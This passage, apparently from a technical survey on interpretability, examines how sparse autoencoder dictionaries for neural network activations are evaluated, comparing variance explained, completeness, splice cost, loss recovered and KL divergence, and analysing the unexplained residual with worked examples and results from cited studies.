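The correction reduces the added loss on every model. Each row comes from one training run and about 18,000 predictions, so a difference as small as the one for Pythia-70M may be noise, but the gain on Qwen is far too large to be noise. If the ablated loss were 12 nats, this gain would raise Qwen's loss recovered from 98.8% to 99.3%. A reader of those two scores alone would probably not notice that the added loss had nearly halved.

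### Lost loss as lost training compute

The increase in loss from splicing in reconstructions, measured in nats, is hard to interpret on its own. Language models improve slowly as training compute grows, so a small increase in loss can undo the gains from a large share of that compute. Gao and colleagues proposed estimating how much training compute an ordinary model would need to reach the spliced model's loss.

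Suppose the models in a family have loss L = 1 + C^(−0.1) nats, where C is training compute as a fraction of the largest model's. The largest model has a loss of 2 nats, a model with half the compute has 2.07, and one with a tenth has 2.26. An increase of 0.07 nats from splicing reconstructions into the largest model is then equivalent to losing half its training compute, and an increase of 0.26 to losing 90%. With an ablated loss of 12 nats, these increases give loss recovered scores of 99.3% and 97.4%.

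Gao and colleagues tested an SAE with 16 million directions on GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. When the SAE's reconstructions replaced GPT-4's activations, the loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The loss recovered, measured against zero ablation, was 98.2%.

The Pythia rows in the table allow a rough version of the same calculation, because the developers trained every model in that family on the same amount of text, so training compute is roughly proportional to model size. With the standard SAE, Pythia-6.9B has a loss of 2.967 + 0.238 = 3.205 nats, slightly worse than the 3.190 of the unmodified Pythia-1.4B. Splicing in the SAE therefore raises the loss about as much as cutting the training compute by four fifths. With the corrected SAE, the loss is 3.180, slightly better than the smaller model's. Delisle and Tan trained these small SAEs on 5 million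 tokens, and larger ones would raise the loss less.

The conversion does not seem to have become standard, and the 2026 papers above report loss recovered or the difference in nats. One obstacle is that it requires a family of smaller models or a scaling law precise enough to replace them. It also compares only average loss, so a spliced GPT-4 that matches the loss of a model trained with a tenth of the compute may get different facts right and make different mistakes.

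### Cross-entropy and KL divergence

While cross-entropy depends only on the token that actually came next, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole output. If the original model gives token i the probability p_i and the spliced model gives it q_i, then

KL = Σ p_i ln(p_i / q_i).

It is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

Cross-entropy is averaged over tokens, so better predictions on some tokens can cancel worse predictions on others. Suppose a language has two words, and the original model gives each a probability of 0.5 at two positions in a text. The spliced model gives the correct word 0.8 at the first position and 0.3125 at the second. Its losses are 0.22 and 1.16 nats, which average 0.69, the same as the original model's. The splice adds no loss, so loss recovered is 100%, although both predictions have changed. The KL divergence between the two models'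 predictions is 0.22 nats at the first position and 0.08 at the second, an average of 0.15.

If the next token were drawn from the original model's distribution p, replacing activations with reconstructions would raise the expected cross-entropy by Σ p_i(−ln q_i) − Σ p_i(−ln p_i), where q is the distribution after the replacement. This equals the KL divergence of q from p. The two measures differ on real text because its tokens are not sampled from the model.

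The choice resembles the earlier one between true labels and the model's own answers, and for the same reason KL divergence better suits a claim about how much of the model a dictionary explains. But it counts every shift in probability, including shifts among words to which the model gave nearly equal probability, and an analyst may reasonably regard some of those shifts as noise.

*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) takes the absolute difference between the original loss and the loss with reconstructions spliced in on each text, then averages across texts. A decrease in loss on one text therefore cannot offset an increase on another, though increases and decreases within a single text can still cancel.

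### What an average over text hides

Increases and decreases in loss on individual tokens often cancel in the average. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) keeps an SAE fixed and trains small changes, called LoRA adapters, to the model around it. Over 15 million validation tokens, the adapters lowered the average spliced loss but raised the loss on 37% of the tokens. Most of the per-token changes, in both directions, were between 0.01 and 1 nat.

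An average also depends mostly on what is common in the text, so a failure confined to rare inputs hardly changes it. Benchmarks test abilities that ordinary web text seldom requires. The same paper tested Google's Gemma 2 models with and without an SAE on MMLU, a set of exam questions, and HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage. Both offer four choices, so chance accuracy is 25%. The "kept" columns rescale accuracy the same way as the completeness score.

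| Model | MMLU, original | MMLU, spliced | Kept | HellaSwag, original | HellaSwag, spliced | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 49.3% | 44.2% | 79% | 55.0% | 50.9% | 86% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.0% | 64.2% | 87% | 61.2% | 58.3% | 92% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 72.1% | 70.9% | 97% | 65.3% | 61.0% | 89% |

The standard errors are half a point or less, so nearly all of these drops are much larger than noise would explain. Splicing at a single layer reduced the smallest model's margin over chance on MMLU by a fifth. Scores on TruthfulQA, a third benchmark, also tended to fall but were too noisy to support firm conclusions. Performance drops further when researchers splice several layers at once.

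*Line of Sight* (2025) found a much larger gap between loss recovered and task accuracy in a model that takes both images and text. Its SAEs' loss recovered, measured against zero ablation, was fairly competitive with results for language-only models. When SAE reconstructions replaced only the activations of image tokens, accuracy on questions about pictures fell slightly. When they replaced the activations of all tokens, accuracy dropped to near chance and the model could not produce a coherent response.

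One possible reason is that a loss test supplies the correct text up to each prediction, so a mistake at one token does not affect the next, while a model that writes its own answer has to continue from its mistakes. The zero-ablation baseline may also have made a large increase in loss from the reconstructions look small.

### Dictionaries trained on the model's output

Squared error is an imperfect guide to which parts of an activation affect the model's output, so one can train the dictionary on that output instead. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways of training SAEs on GPT-2 small. All three penalise the sum of the scores, as ordinary SAEs do, and keep the language model's weights fixed.

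- The local SAE minimises the squared error of the reconstruction.
- The end-to-end SAE minimises the KL divergence between the original and the spliced output, and has no term for reconstruction.
- The third kind minimises the KL divergence plus the squared error between the original and spliced activations at all later layers.

When reconstructions replaced activations, both kinds of SAE trained on the model's output increased the loss by less than 45% as much as the local SAE with the same number of active features. Braun and colleagues then picked three SAEs at layer 6 that increased the loss by similar amounts.

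| Training | Active features per token (L0) | Features in use | Splice cost (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end with later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The local SAE needs about two and a half times as many active features as the end-to-end SAE to recover the same amount of loss, so many of its features must describe variation that matters little to the predictions. Doubling the local SAE's training data or making its dictionary two thirds larger did not noticeably close the gap. The end-to-end SAE took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train as the local one.

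The end-to-end SAE had a serious drawback. Although the output was about the same, its activations were much further from the original ones at every later layer, so the spliced model was reaching its answer through different intermediate computations.

For example, suppose that an activation has two numbers, that the next layer copies both, and that the last layer adds them to get the output. On real inputs the second number is always 0, so an activation might be (3, 0) and the output 3. A dictionary that reconstructs this activation as (0, 3) also gives an output of 3. Its KL divergence and splice cost are zero and its loss recovered is 100%, but it puts the concept on an axis that the model never uses on real inputs, so it gives a wrong description of where the model keeps the information.

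The term for later layers would penalize this error, because the next layer would hold (0, 3) instead of (3, 0). In GPT-2, it reduced the errors at later layers to about the local SAE's level while keeping most of the gain in sparsity. It can't penalize every error at the spliced layer, since a different activation there may lead to the same activations afterwards.

Braun and colleagues consider the objection, known as Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes the target of training. They reply that interpretability should prefer explanations that account for more of a network's performance, so it is right to train for this directly. This justifies the goal, but after a dictionary has been trained on KL divergence, a small increase in loss when its reconstructions replace the activations is weaker evidence that the model uses the dictionary's directions. Checking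 the errors at later layers then becomes essential.

Later work made the gains cheaper. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, trains an SAE on squared error as usual and adds the KL divergence only for the last 25 million tokens, between 0.5% and 10% of a typical training run. The loss is

½ (squared error + α × KL),

where α is reset for each batch so that the two terms have equal size. Keeping the squared error discourages detours, since an SAE that trains on KL divergence alone drifts away from the original activations. The short final stage cut the splice cost by 20 to 50%. On Gemma-2-2B it matched or beat full end-to-end training with 40, 80 or 160 active features, in about half the time, but did worse with 20.

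Karvonen also found that several fixes, including adapters on the model and small linear corrections after the SAE, each reduced the loss added by splicing in the SAE, but combining them helped little more than using one. A rank-2 correction, which can change the SAE's output along only two directions, gave more than half of the full benefit. Much of the recoverable loss therefore seems to come from one simple error rather than many missing concepts. Some of the added loss can come from a badly adjusted decoder even when the concept scores already contain what the model needs, as in the earlier example of a decoder that doubled every reconstruction.

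A smaller increase in loss when reconstructions replaced activations did not reliably mean better features. On the SAEBench tests, as this increase shrank, older SAEs, which penalize the sum of the scores, got better at detecting known concepts with a single feature and at changing one attribute of a subject without disturbing others. They got worse at removing a misleading correlation from a classifier. The results depended on both the type of SAE and the test.

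*Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* instead adapts the model to the SAE. On Gemma-2-2B, this training reached a spliced loss of 2.59 nats in 12 hours, while end-to-end training took 79 hours to reach the same loss. Activations after the splice were also slightly closer to the original model's with the adapters than without them, so the lower loss did not come from computing the prediction in a way less like the original's. With the SAE in place, the adapters raised MMLU accuracy from 44.2% to 45.8%, still below the original model's 49.3%. These improvements are in the adapted model, so they are not evidence that the SAE captures more of the original.

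## How the three measures limit and contradict one another

If a decoder returned every activation unchanged, all three measures would give a perfect score. The spliced model would behave identically to the original, and the concept scores would contain all the information needed for the prediction, because the decoder could rebuild the activation from them. Kůr and colleagues prove how much of this holds when the reconstruction is approximate.

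### Two inequalities and their proof

Their theorem links the three errors defined at the start: the recovery error of the best prediction from the concept scores, the splice error of the spliced model's output, and the reconstruction error of the rebuilt activation. Each is a root mean square, the square root of the average over inputs of the squared distance between two vectors.

The theorem is

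recovery error ≤ splice error ≤ L × reconstruction error

where L limits how sharply the later layers respond. If two activations are a distance t apart, their outputs under g are at most L × t apart.

The spliced model decodes the concept scores and applies g, so its output is a function of those scores. The best such function cannot have a larger error than the spliced model, which gives the left-hand inequality. For a single input, the outputs g(a) and g(â) differ by at most L × ‖a − â‖, by the definition of L. Squaring, averaging and taking the root preserve this bound, which gives the right-hand inequality.

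The left-hand inequality requires the set of allowed recovery maps to include the decoder followed by g. If an analyst allows only linear maps at an early layer, the resulting prediction may be worse than the spliced model's. The right-hand inequality requires L to hold for every pair of activations, including reconstructions that resemble no real activation. Both inequalities require all quantities to be computed on the same inputs, and both concern the model's own outputs rather than the true labels.

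The theorem extends to the metrics in common use. The squared reconstruction error equals FVU × V, where V is the total variance of the activations. If g outputs class scores, the cross-entropy loss changes by at most √2 times the distance between two score vectors, because the slope of the loss with respect to the scores never exceeds √2 in length. Putting these together gives

splice cost ≤ √2 × L × √(FVU × V).

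High variance explained therefore does limit the splice cost, but the limit depends on L and V, and the percentage alone reveals neither.

### Why the bound is loose

Kůr and colleagues tested the theorem on ResNet-50 with 25,000 ImageNet images per run. They fitted PCA, NMF, k-means, a sparse autoencoder and an autoencoder with a nonlinear decoder, each with 5, 25 and 50 concepts. When they cut the network just before the final linear step, L was the largest factor by which the weight matrix can stretch a vector, so they could compute it exactly. The splice error at this cut was 25 to 27% of the bound for every method. When they cut one step earlier, before the network averages over 49 image locations, the error was 9 to 11% of the bound.

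The bound assumes that the whole reconstruction error points in the direction that g amplifies most. The real errors were spread over many directions, which explains the factor of about four at the later cut. At the earlier cut, errors at different locations also partly cancelled when the network averaged them.

A bound that is four or ten times too high can still be useful, but both tests used a single linear map for g, with or without averaging. When many layers follow the cut, the standard way to get L is to multiply their constants. Twenty layers with a constant of 2 each give about a million, so a reconstruction error of 0.001 would allow an output error of 1,000. The actual output error would come near that only if the reconstruction error lay along the most sensitive direction of every layer it passed through. Language models are harder still to bound this way, because a standard attention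 layer has no finite constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large.

The left-hand inequality was much tighter. Recovery maps that Kůr and colleagues trained on the concept scores reduced the spliced model's error by at most 9%, so the decoder and g already used the scores well. But a better map could exist, and the definition allows any function. If no two images in a finite set have identical scores, a lookup table from scores to outputs would have a recovery error of exactly 0 on that set. Recovery error is therefore meaningful only on inputs not used to fit the map.

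Neither inequality holds in reverse. A small recovery error does not guarantee a small splice error, because the decoder may produce poor reconstructions from good scores, as in the earlier example where it doubled every reconstruction. A small splice error does not guarantee a small reconstruction error, because most of the decoder's error may not affect the later layers' output.

### When PCA gives the most complete concepts

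Yeh and colleagues prove that under certain conditions the two kinds of error rank sets of directions identically. They use a version of the completeness score that replaces accuracy with the squared distance between the recovered output and the true label. The first m principal components maximise this score among all sets of m directions if

- g preserves distances, so that activations a distance t apart give outputs a distance t apart;
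- the model is perfect, and gives the true class a probability of 1 on every validation input;
- each input has a single activation vector, and its concept scores are plain inner products with no threshold;
- the recovery map is linear.

The best linear recovery map then projects each activation onto the space spanned by the concept directions. PCA chooses the m directions that minimise the average squared distance between activations and their projections. Since g preserves distances, these directions also minimise the error in the outputs, and since the outputs equal the labels, they minimise the distance to the labels too. This is the case of the theorem above where L is 1 and the right-hand inequality is an equality.

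Preserving distances is the hardest of these conditions to meet. The last step of ResNet-50 maps 2,048 numbers to 1,000 class scores, so activations can differ along at least 1,048 independent directions without changing the scores. Yeh and colleagues' own experiments don't meet the other conditions. Their animal and film-review classifiers were 90% accurate, the image networks have many vectors per picture, and the recovery map is a two-layer network. Yeh and colleagues call the assumptions extremely stringent and present the result only to show what PCA and completeness have in common.

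### One large coordinate and one that matters

Suppose an activation has two independent coordinates, u and v, both with mean 0. The coordinate u has a variance of 99 and doesn't affect the model's output. The coordinate v is +1 or −1 with equal probability, so its variance is 1. The model computes the class score 2.2v, which gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 when v is +1 and 0.1 when v is −1. The true label is "yes" exactly when v is +1, so the model's loss is −ln 0.9 = 0.105 nats. Replacing the activation with its mean, (0, 0), gives both answers a probability of 0.5 and raises the loss to 0.693 nats.

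The table gives scores for three dictionaries. One keeps only u, another keeps only v, and the last keeps both but has a faulty decoder that reverses the sign of v.

| Reconstruction | Variance explained | Completeness score | Splice cost (nats) | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (u, 0) | 99% | 0 | 0.588 | 0% |
| (0, v) | 1% | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| (u, −v) | 96% | 1 | 2.197 | −274% |

PCA with one component would choose u, which is useless for the prediction. The third dictionary scores very high on variance explained and perfectly on completeness, but the spliced model gives the wrong answer every time.

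The theorem holds in all three rows. For (u, 0), the recovery error, the splice error and the bound are all 2.2, so the bound is exact. For (0, v), both errors are 0, but the bound is 2.2 × √99 = 21.9. The bound is about ten times higher for the dictionary that reproduces the model perfectly than for the one that reproduces nothing.

Braun and colleagues found a real direction much like u in GPT-2 small. Before layer 10, the direction of greatest variance is almost exactly the direction of the outlier activations at the first token. The SAE they trained on squared error accurately reproduces the component along this direction at every token. For the SAE trained on the model's output and later layers, the correlation between the component in the SAE's input and in its output is 0.996 at the first token but only 0.262 at other tokens. To test whether this mattered, Braun and colleagues replaced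 the component at those other tokens with its value from a different text. The KL divergence from the original output was 0.01, the smallest for any of the first 30 principal components.

Removing the variation along the first principal component (PC1), the direction of greatest variance, sometimes raises the loss a lot and sometimes only a little. When Delisle and Tan fixed the coefficient of PC1 at its average in Qwen-2.5-7B, the loss rose from 2.58 to 8.44 nats. In Gemma-2-2B, where PC1 holds 78% of the variance, the same change added only 0.18 nats. Their SAE for Gemma-2-2B misses less than 5% of the variance but adds 0.09 nats, half as much. Losing a given share of variance can therefore raise the loss by very different amounts, depending on where in the activation that variance lies.

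Weighting each direction by its effect on the output would fix the two-coordinate example, but it would not help with an XOR of ten equally variable features. All ten affect the output equally, so any nine would still hold 90% of the variance, even though their completeness score is 0.

Fixing the sparsity does not remove the ambiguity either. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that two reconstructions can have the same squared error and the same L0 while each preserves a quantity that the other distorts. For example, suppose two inputs have activations (1, 0) and (0, 1), and each is reconstructed with one active direction. One dictionary returns (0.5, 0) and (0, 1), and another returns (1, 0) and (0, 0.5). Their errors are equal, but a model that uses only the second number would get its exact value from the first dictionary and half the signal from the other.

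### Real dictionaries that change places

The clearest reversal within a single model comes from three SAEs that Braun and colleagues compared at layer 6 of GPT-2 small. The SAE trained on the output and later layers added less loss when spliced in and had fewer active features than the one trained on squared error, but it reproduced the activation's direction and length less accurately. After the first token, its reconstructions averaged 56% of the original length, compared with 92% for the SAE trained on squared error. The SAE trained on the output alone averaged 31%, though splicing it in added about as much loss as splicing in the SAE trained on squared error. Shrinking a vector to 31% of its length produces a squared error equal to 48% of its original squared length, even if the direction is exactly right.

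GPT-2 tolerates this shrinkage because it rescales the residual stream to a standard length before each component reads it, so a short vector can have the same effect as a long one. The rescaling does not compensate fully, because later layers add their own outputs to a stream that is now too small, which changes the proportions of the sum. Variance explained counts all of the shrinkage as error, whereas splice cost counts only what the rescaling does not undo.

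Karvonen found a similar separation when fine-tuning an SAE for Gemma-2-2B. Training on KL divergence alone reached practically the same loss as training on KL divergence and squared error together, but gave much worse squared error. Features can also differ between SAEs that increase the model's loss by similar amounts when spliced in. Among such SAEs, those trained end to end scored notably lower on several SAEBench tests, including the test for changing one attribute of a subject while leaving others alone.

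These reversals appear when the training objectives differ, and the measures usually agree on which of two dictionaries is better when both have the same objective, model and layer. When Delisle and Tan removed PC1 before training, total variance explained rose and the splice cost fell on all nine models. The sizes of the two improvements matched less closely. In Pythia-1.4B, the error outside PC1 fell by 1.6% and the splice cost by 10.4%, while in Llama-3.1-8B they fell by 4.9% and 3.2%.

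Across models, variance explained and splice cost no longer agree. Of the nine standard SAEs, Qwen-2.5-7B's explains the most variance, 99.96%, but has only the sixth-lowest splice cost, 0.115 nats. Gemma-2-9B's explains the least, 93.3%, and has the lowest splice cost, 0.080 nats, almost the same as GPT-2's. The rank correlation between the two measures is −0.08, where 1 would mean identical orderings and −1 reversed ones. Counting only the variance outside PC1 raises the correlation to 0.15, so the massive activations don't fully explain the disagreement.

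A percentage does not show the absolute size of the error. Qwen's unexplained 0.04% amounts to an average squared error of about 1,540 per token, while GPT-2's 0.44% amounts to about 570. The raw errors are not comparable across models either, because each model's later layers respond differently to an error of a given size.

Short training may also produce some of the reversals between models. The blog post *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* compares SAEs trained on 10 million tokens for Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. With 32 active features, the larger model's SAE explained more variance, but splicing it in raised the loss by 28.6%, compared with 26.9% for the smaller model. After training on 100 million tokens, the increase was 8.0% for the larger model and 10.2% for the smaller one. Delisle and Tan trained their SAEs on 5 million tokens, and their ranking might also change with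 longer training.

A bigger dictionary can also do worse on splicing. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* reports that, for attention outputs, SAEs with about 65,000 directions preserved the model's performance less consistently than SAEs with 16,000 at the same L0.

### Scores above 100% and agreement on the wrong concepts

A splice can even lower the loss. The SAE method in *ScopeSAE* (2026) chooses which layer to decode from and reaches a loss recovered of 1.03 with 64 active features. The loss stayed below the original model's even when the choice of layer depended only on the model's own top prediction, a check for whether that choice leaks information about the correct answer. In a simpler case from Delisle and Tan's data, removing the second principal component from Gemma-2-9B lowered the loss from 2.759 to 2.665 nats.

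An exact reconstruction gives a loss recovered of 1, so a value above 1 means that the spliced model's outputs differ from the original's and that the differences happened to lower the loss on this text. KL divergence would count those differences as error.

The wrong concepts can also score better on all three measures. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) trained SAEs on artificial data with known features and allowed them fewer active features than the data contained. Under this limit, the trained SAEs had a lower squared error than the true dictionary, because they merged features that tend to occur together.

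For example, suppose the true features are (1, 0) and (0, 1). They occur together in 80% of inputs, and each occurs alone in 10%. A dictionary has two directions but can use only one per input. The true dictionary rebuilds (1, 1) as (1, 0) or (0, 1), with a squared error of 1, so its average error is 0.8. A dictionary with the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (1, 0) rebuilds (1, 1) and (1, 0) exactly. It rebuilds (0, 1) as (0.5, 0.5), with a squared error of 0.5, so its average error is 0.05.

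If the model's output is the sum of the two numbers, the merged dictionary also gives the right output on every input, so its recovery and splice errors are 0. The true dictionary gives 1 instead of 2 whenever the features occur together. Variance explained, completeness and splice error all rank the merged dictionary higher, although it has a direction that matches neither feature. The true dictionary would reconstruct every input if two directions could be active, which is a reason to compare dictionaries at several values of L0.

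The table sets out what each measure holds fixed, what it ignores and when to use it.

| Measure | Holds fixed | Ignores | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness score | The concept scores and usually g, while the recovery map can vary | Whether the decoder works, and whether the model uses the information | To test whether a set of concepts contains enough to predict the output, alongside a random set of the same size |
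| Variance explained | The encoder and decoder | How the later layers respond to each error | To compare dictionaries for one model and layer at equal L0, when nobody knows in advance which outputs will matter |
| Splice cost or loss recovered | The encoder, the decoder and the later layers | Errors that the later layers absorb, and changes that cancel in the average | To support a claim about the running model, alongside KL divergence and the errors at later layers |

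## What the unexplained residual contains

A dictionary that explains 80% of the variance leaves the other 20% in the residual. Some interpretability researchers use "dark matter" to mean features too rare for current methods to find, and others use it to mean the variance that a given dictionary leaves unexplained. A model may have many of these rare features but little unexplained variance, because even a billion features may add almost nothing to the variance if they hardly ever occur.

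### Features too rare to find

Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, made the argument about rare features in a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). The company had trained a sparse autoencoder that found 13 million features in its language model, Claude, including features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods. But Claude can also answer questions about the city's small coffee shops and street intersections. Olah estimates that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such businesses, streets and parks, which suggests at least a hundred times as many features, each much rarer in the training text. He adds that a network may have features for single memorised passages, which would be rarer still.

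A dictionary can also miss more common knowledge. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) cites earlier work in which Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but a dictionary with 34 million directions had features for only about 60% of the boroughs.

The estimate assumes that each thing the model has learned about has its own direction at the layer under study. A model could instead represent a café by combining features for coffee, the city and a street name, and store facts about the café in its weights. The number of features would then be far below a billion. Anthropic asks readers to treat the notes as a colleague's preliminary thoughts.

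The share of variance that rare features account for depends on how quickly feature frequency falls. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) assume that the i-th most common feature occurs with probability proportional to 1/i^(1+α). If every feature adds the same variance whenever it occurs, and a dictionary has learned the 13 million most common features, the remaining features account for about 0.02% of the variance when α is 0.5, 0.3% when α is 0.34, and 30% when α is 0.07.

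Nobody knows the true α, so on present evidence rare features could account for almost none of the missing variance or for most of it. The values 0.34 and 0.07 come from scaling laws for language models, which Michaud and colleagues regard as a highly speculative guide. They also plotted how often the features of some Gemma Scope SAEs fire, found slopes of −0.57 and −0.74, and took these to imply an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. But under their formula the slope is −(1 + α), so those slopes imply a negative α, and rare features would account for an even larger share of the missing variance.

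### A floor under the reconstruction error

If missing features were the whole explanation, the error should keep falling towards zero as dictionaries grow. Gao and colleagues found that a curve that levels off fitted their results much better. For SAEs trained on GPT-4 with n directions and k active features, they fitted

FVU = e^(−0.50) × k^0.26 × n^(−0.017 − 0.042 ln k) + e^(−1.32) × k^(−0.085)

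The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows. The second does not depend on n, so the total cannot fall below it. The table gives the formula's values for 64 active features, and its last row extrapolates to a dictionary a hundred times the size of their largest.

| Directions in the dictionary | Part that shrinks with size | Floor | Total unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 131,000 | 18.7% | 18.8% | 37.4% |
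| 1 million | 12.5% | 18.8% | 31.3% |
| 17 million | 7.4% | 18.8% | 26.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 3.1% | 18.8% | 21.8% |

If the law holds, all the additional features that dictionaries larger than 17 million directions could find would together explain at most 7.4% of the variance. Olah's missing features could number in the billions and still fit within that figure. Explaining the remaining 18.8% would require something other than a larger dictionary. Doubling k, the number of active features, lowers this floor by only about 6%.

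Gao and colleagues had not expected the error to have a floor. They suggest that activations may contain structure other than sparse features and, in the extreme case, unstructured noise. To test how noise behaves, they trained SAEs on 768-dimensional random Gaussian vectors. The error fell in proportion to n^(−0.04), where n is the dictionary size, compared with about n^(−0.26) for GPT-2 small, whose activations are also 768-dimensional. Doubling the dictionary therefore cuts the error by about 3% on noise and 16% on real activations. In a mixture of the two, the error would fall quickly at first and then barely at all.

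The error floor cannot be strictly permanent, since a dictionary with one entry per activation would have no error. But it holds at the dictionary sizes people can train, so it is still a practical problem.

### A linear prediction of the error

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the residual in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. They took released SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3.1-8B and collected about 247,000 activations from 300 passages. They left out the first 200 tokens of each passage because SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily. They fitted predictors on 150,000 activations and scored them on the rest.

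The first predictor estimates the squared length of the residual from a weighted sum of the activation's entries. It explained 70% to 95% of the variation across tokens, though it did worse in the first and last few layers. Except in the earliest layers, it did much better than predictions based on the token's identity, the number of active features, the activation's length or the model's loss.

Missing features could explain why the length is so predictable. Suppose the dictionary lacks two features at right angles, (2, 0) and (0, 3), each either present or absent. When both are present, the residual is (2, 3), and its squared length and its inner product with the fixed vector (2, 3) are both 13. When only the first is present, both numbers are 4. The inner product, which is a weighted sum of the residual's coordinates, equals the squared length for every combination. The match is no longer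 exact when features vary in strength or are not at right angles.

Engels and colleagues then predicted the whole residual vector by multiplying the activation by a fitted matrix. This explained between 15% and 72% of the residual's variance, and less for larger dictionaries and for those with more active features. The cosine between the predicted residual and the activation was about 0.5. It would have been near 1 if the matrix had only corrected shrinkage, the tendency of SAE reconstructions to be too short (by about 10% in Gemma Scope).

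The part of the residual that the matrix predicts is the linear error, and the rest is the nonlinear error. At the middle layers of the two Gemma models, the nonlinear error remained a roughly constant share of the activation's variance as dictionaries grew, when the number of active features was fixed. For example, suppose a small dictionary leaves 30% of the variance unexplained and the matrix predicts half of that, so the linear and nonlinear errors are 15% each. If a larger dictionary leaves 20% unexplained and the matrix predicts a quarter of that, the linear error falls to 5% while the nonlinear error is still 15%.

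At the other layers examined, the nonlinear error fell somewhat as dictionary size increased, although few SAEs were available there. Allowing more active features also reduced it.

For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues combined this result with a power law and a floor like that of Gao and colleagues. The fitted floor lay above the constant nonlinear error, which gives a split into three parts:

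- absent features, the error that disappears as the dictionary grows;
- linear error that remains at any size, which is the gap between the floor and the nonlinear error;
- nonlinear error.

The split depends on extrapolating both trends to dictionaries that nobody has trained.

Large SAEs also had high error on the same tokens as small ones. For pairs of SAEs at this layer, multiplying the small SAE's squared error on each token by one constant predicted most of the variation in the large SAE's error. The prediction weakened as the difference in size grew. On a sample of 100 tokens, the linear error shrank with dictionary size while the nonlinear error on each token stayed about the same. This pattern is more consistent with an error floor than with a handful of missing features, because learning those features would reduce error only on the tokens where they occur. It would also arise if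 every token contained many missing features.

### Are the two parts different in kind?

A regression splits the error into linear and nonlinear parts, so the split may not correspond to anything in the model. Engels and colleagues ran several tests to see whether the two parts behave differently.

Across 329 SAEs, the length of the nonlinear error was noticeably harder to predict than that of the linear error, which suggests that the nonlinear error contains fewer missing features.

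They also trained new SAEs on each part of the error from one Gemma 2 9B SAE, chosen because the two parts were about equal in size. The SAE trained on the nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, and the one trained on the linear error left 54%. A language model then wrote descriptions of 1,000 features from each SAE and used them to predict where the features would fire. It did about 5 percentage points better on the features from the linear error. Both differences are modest, and since an SAE could explain 41% of the variance in the nonlinear error, that error has some structure.

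The splicing test replaced the activation with the SAE's reconstruction plus either the linear or the nonlinear part of the error. Each part recovered roughly as much of the lost performance as its size would suggest, and the linear part perhaps slightly more. Omitting the nonlinear error therefore hurts the model's performance.

Engels and colleagues also tested whether the SAE's encoder was assigning poor scores. They kept the learned directions and replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, which searches for the best scores for each activation separately, using the same number of active features. The total FVU fell by 3 to 5%, but the nonlinear error hardly changed. The encoder's mistakes therefore seem to be mostly linear.

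Information from earlier in the network predicted the error better. In Gemma 2, the activation after layer 20 is the sum of the activation after layer 19 and the outputs of layer 20's attention and MLP components. Reconstructions of these three parts predicted 4 to 14% of the nonlinear error and 6 to 10% of the total error, which could slightly reduce the error nodes in circuit diagrams. The SAE's own reconstruction predicted 50% of the nonlinear error, but this is inflated because the nonlinear error is partly a function of the reconstruction.

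### What the linear test can identify

To explain these results, Engels and colleagues model an activation as a sparse sum of features plus a dense component, which covers anything that a few directions can't represent. The residual then has three sources: the dense component, features missing from the dictionary, and errors that the SAE introduces when it reconstructs the features it has learned. They suggest that the linear error consists mostly of missing features and the dense component, while the nonlinear error consists mostly of errors the SAE introduces.

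To check this, they used an SAE's reconstructions as artificial activations whose features they knew. They deleted features to imitate missing ones, added random noise to the activations to imitate a dense component, and added noise to the SAE's output to imitate introduced errors. Their estimate of the dense component correlated at 0.98 with the amount of noise added to the activations, and their estimate of introduced errors at 0.90 with the noise added to the output. The method did not work as expected when they built the artificial activations from random directions, so it depends on some property of the directions that SAEs learn.

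The labels can also mislead when noise and features share directions. Suppose a feature contributes a number with variance 9, noise adds a number with variance 1 along the same direction, and a perfect SAE recovers the feature exactly. The residual is then pure noise. The best linear prediction of the noise is 0.1 times the total, which explains only 10% of the noise's variance. The test would classify the other 90% as nonlinear error, although the SAE made no mistake. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that the nonlinear error is only an upper limit on the error the SAE introduces.

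### Four candidates

The table sets out what each proposed source of the residual predicts. A real residual may contain all four.

| Candidate | Effect of a larger dictionary | Can a linear map predict the error? |
|---|---|---|
| Rare features | The error keeps falling | Mostly, if they lie in directions that the learned features leave free |
| Curved or multidimensional concepts | The error falls slowly, and more slowly when a concept has many dimensions | Only in part, since the error depends on the position along the curve |
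| Errors made by the SAE | Little change if the cause is the training method | Mostly not, apart from simple shrinkage |
| Noise | Almost no change | Only where the noise has directions to itself |

**Rare features.** If a dictionary misses medical concepts because they are rare in general text, training on medical text should recover them. O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs on layer 20 of the two Gemma 2 models, using about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. Their SAEs explained 15 to 20% more variance than Gemma Scope SAEs of the same size and recovered more of the loss at every sparsity tested. On Gemma 2 9B, a linear map also predicted less of the remaining error. The medical SAEs had features for infectious mononucleosis and hair cells in the ear, while the features listed for Gemma Scope on medical text include ones for the word "often" and the articles "a" and "an".

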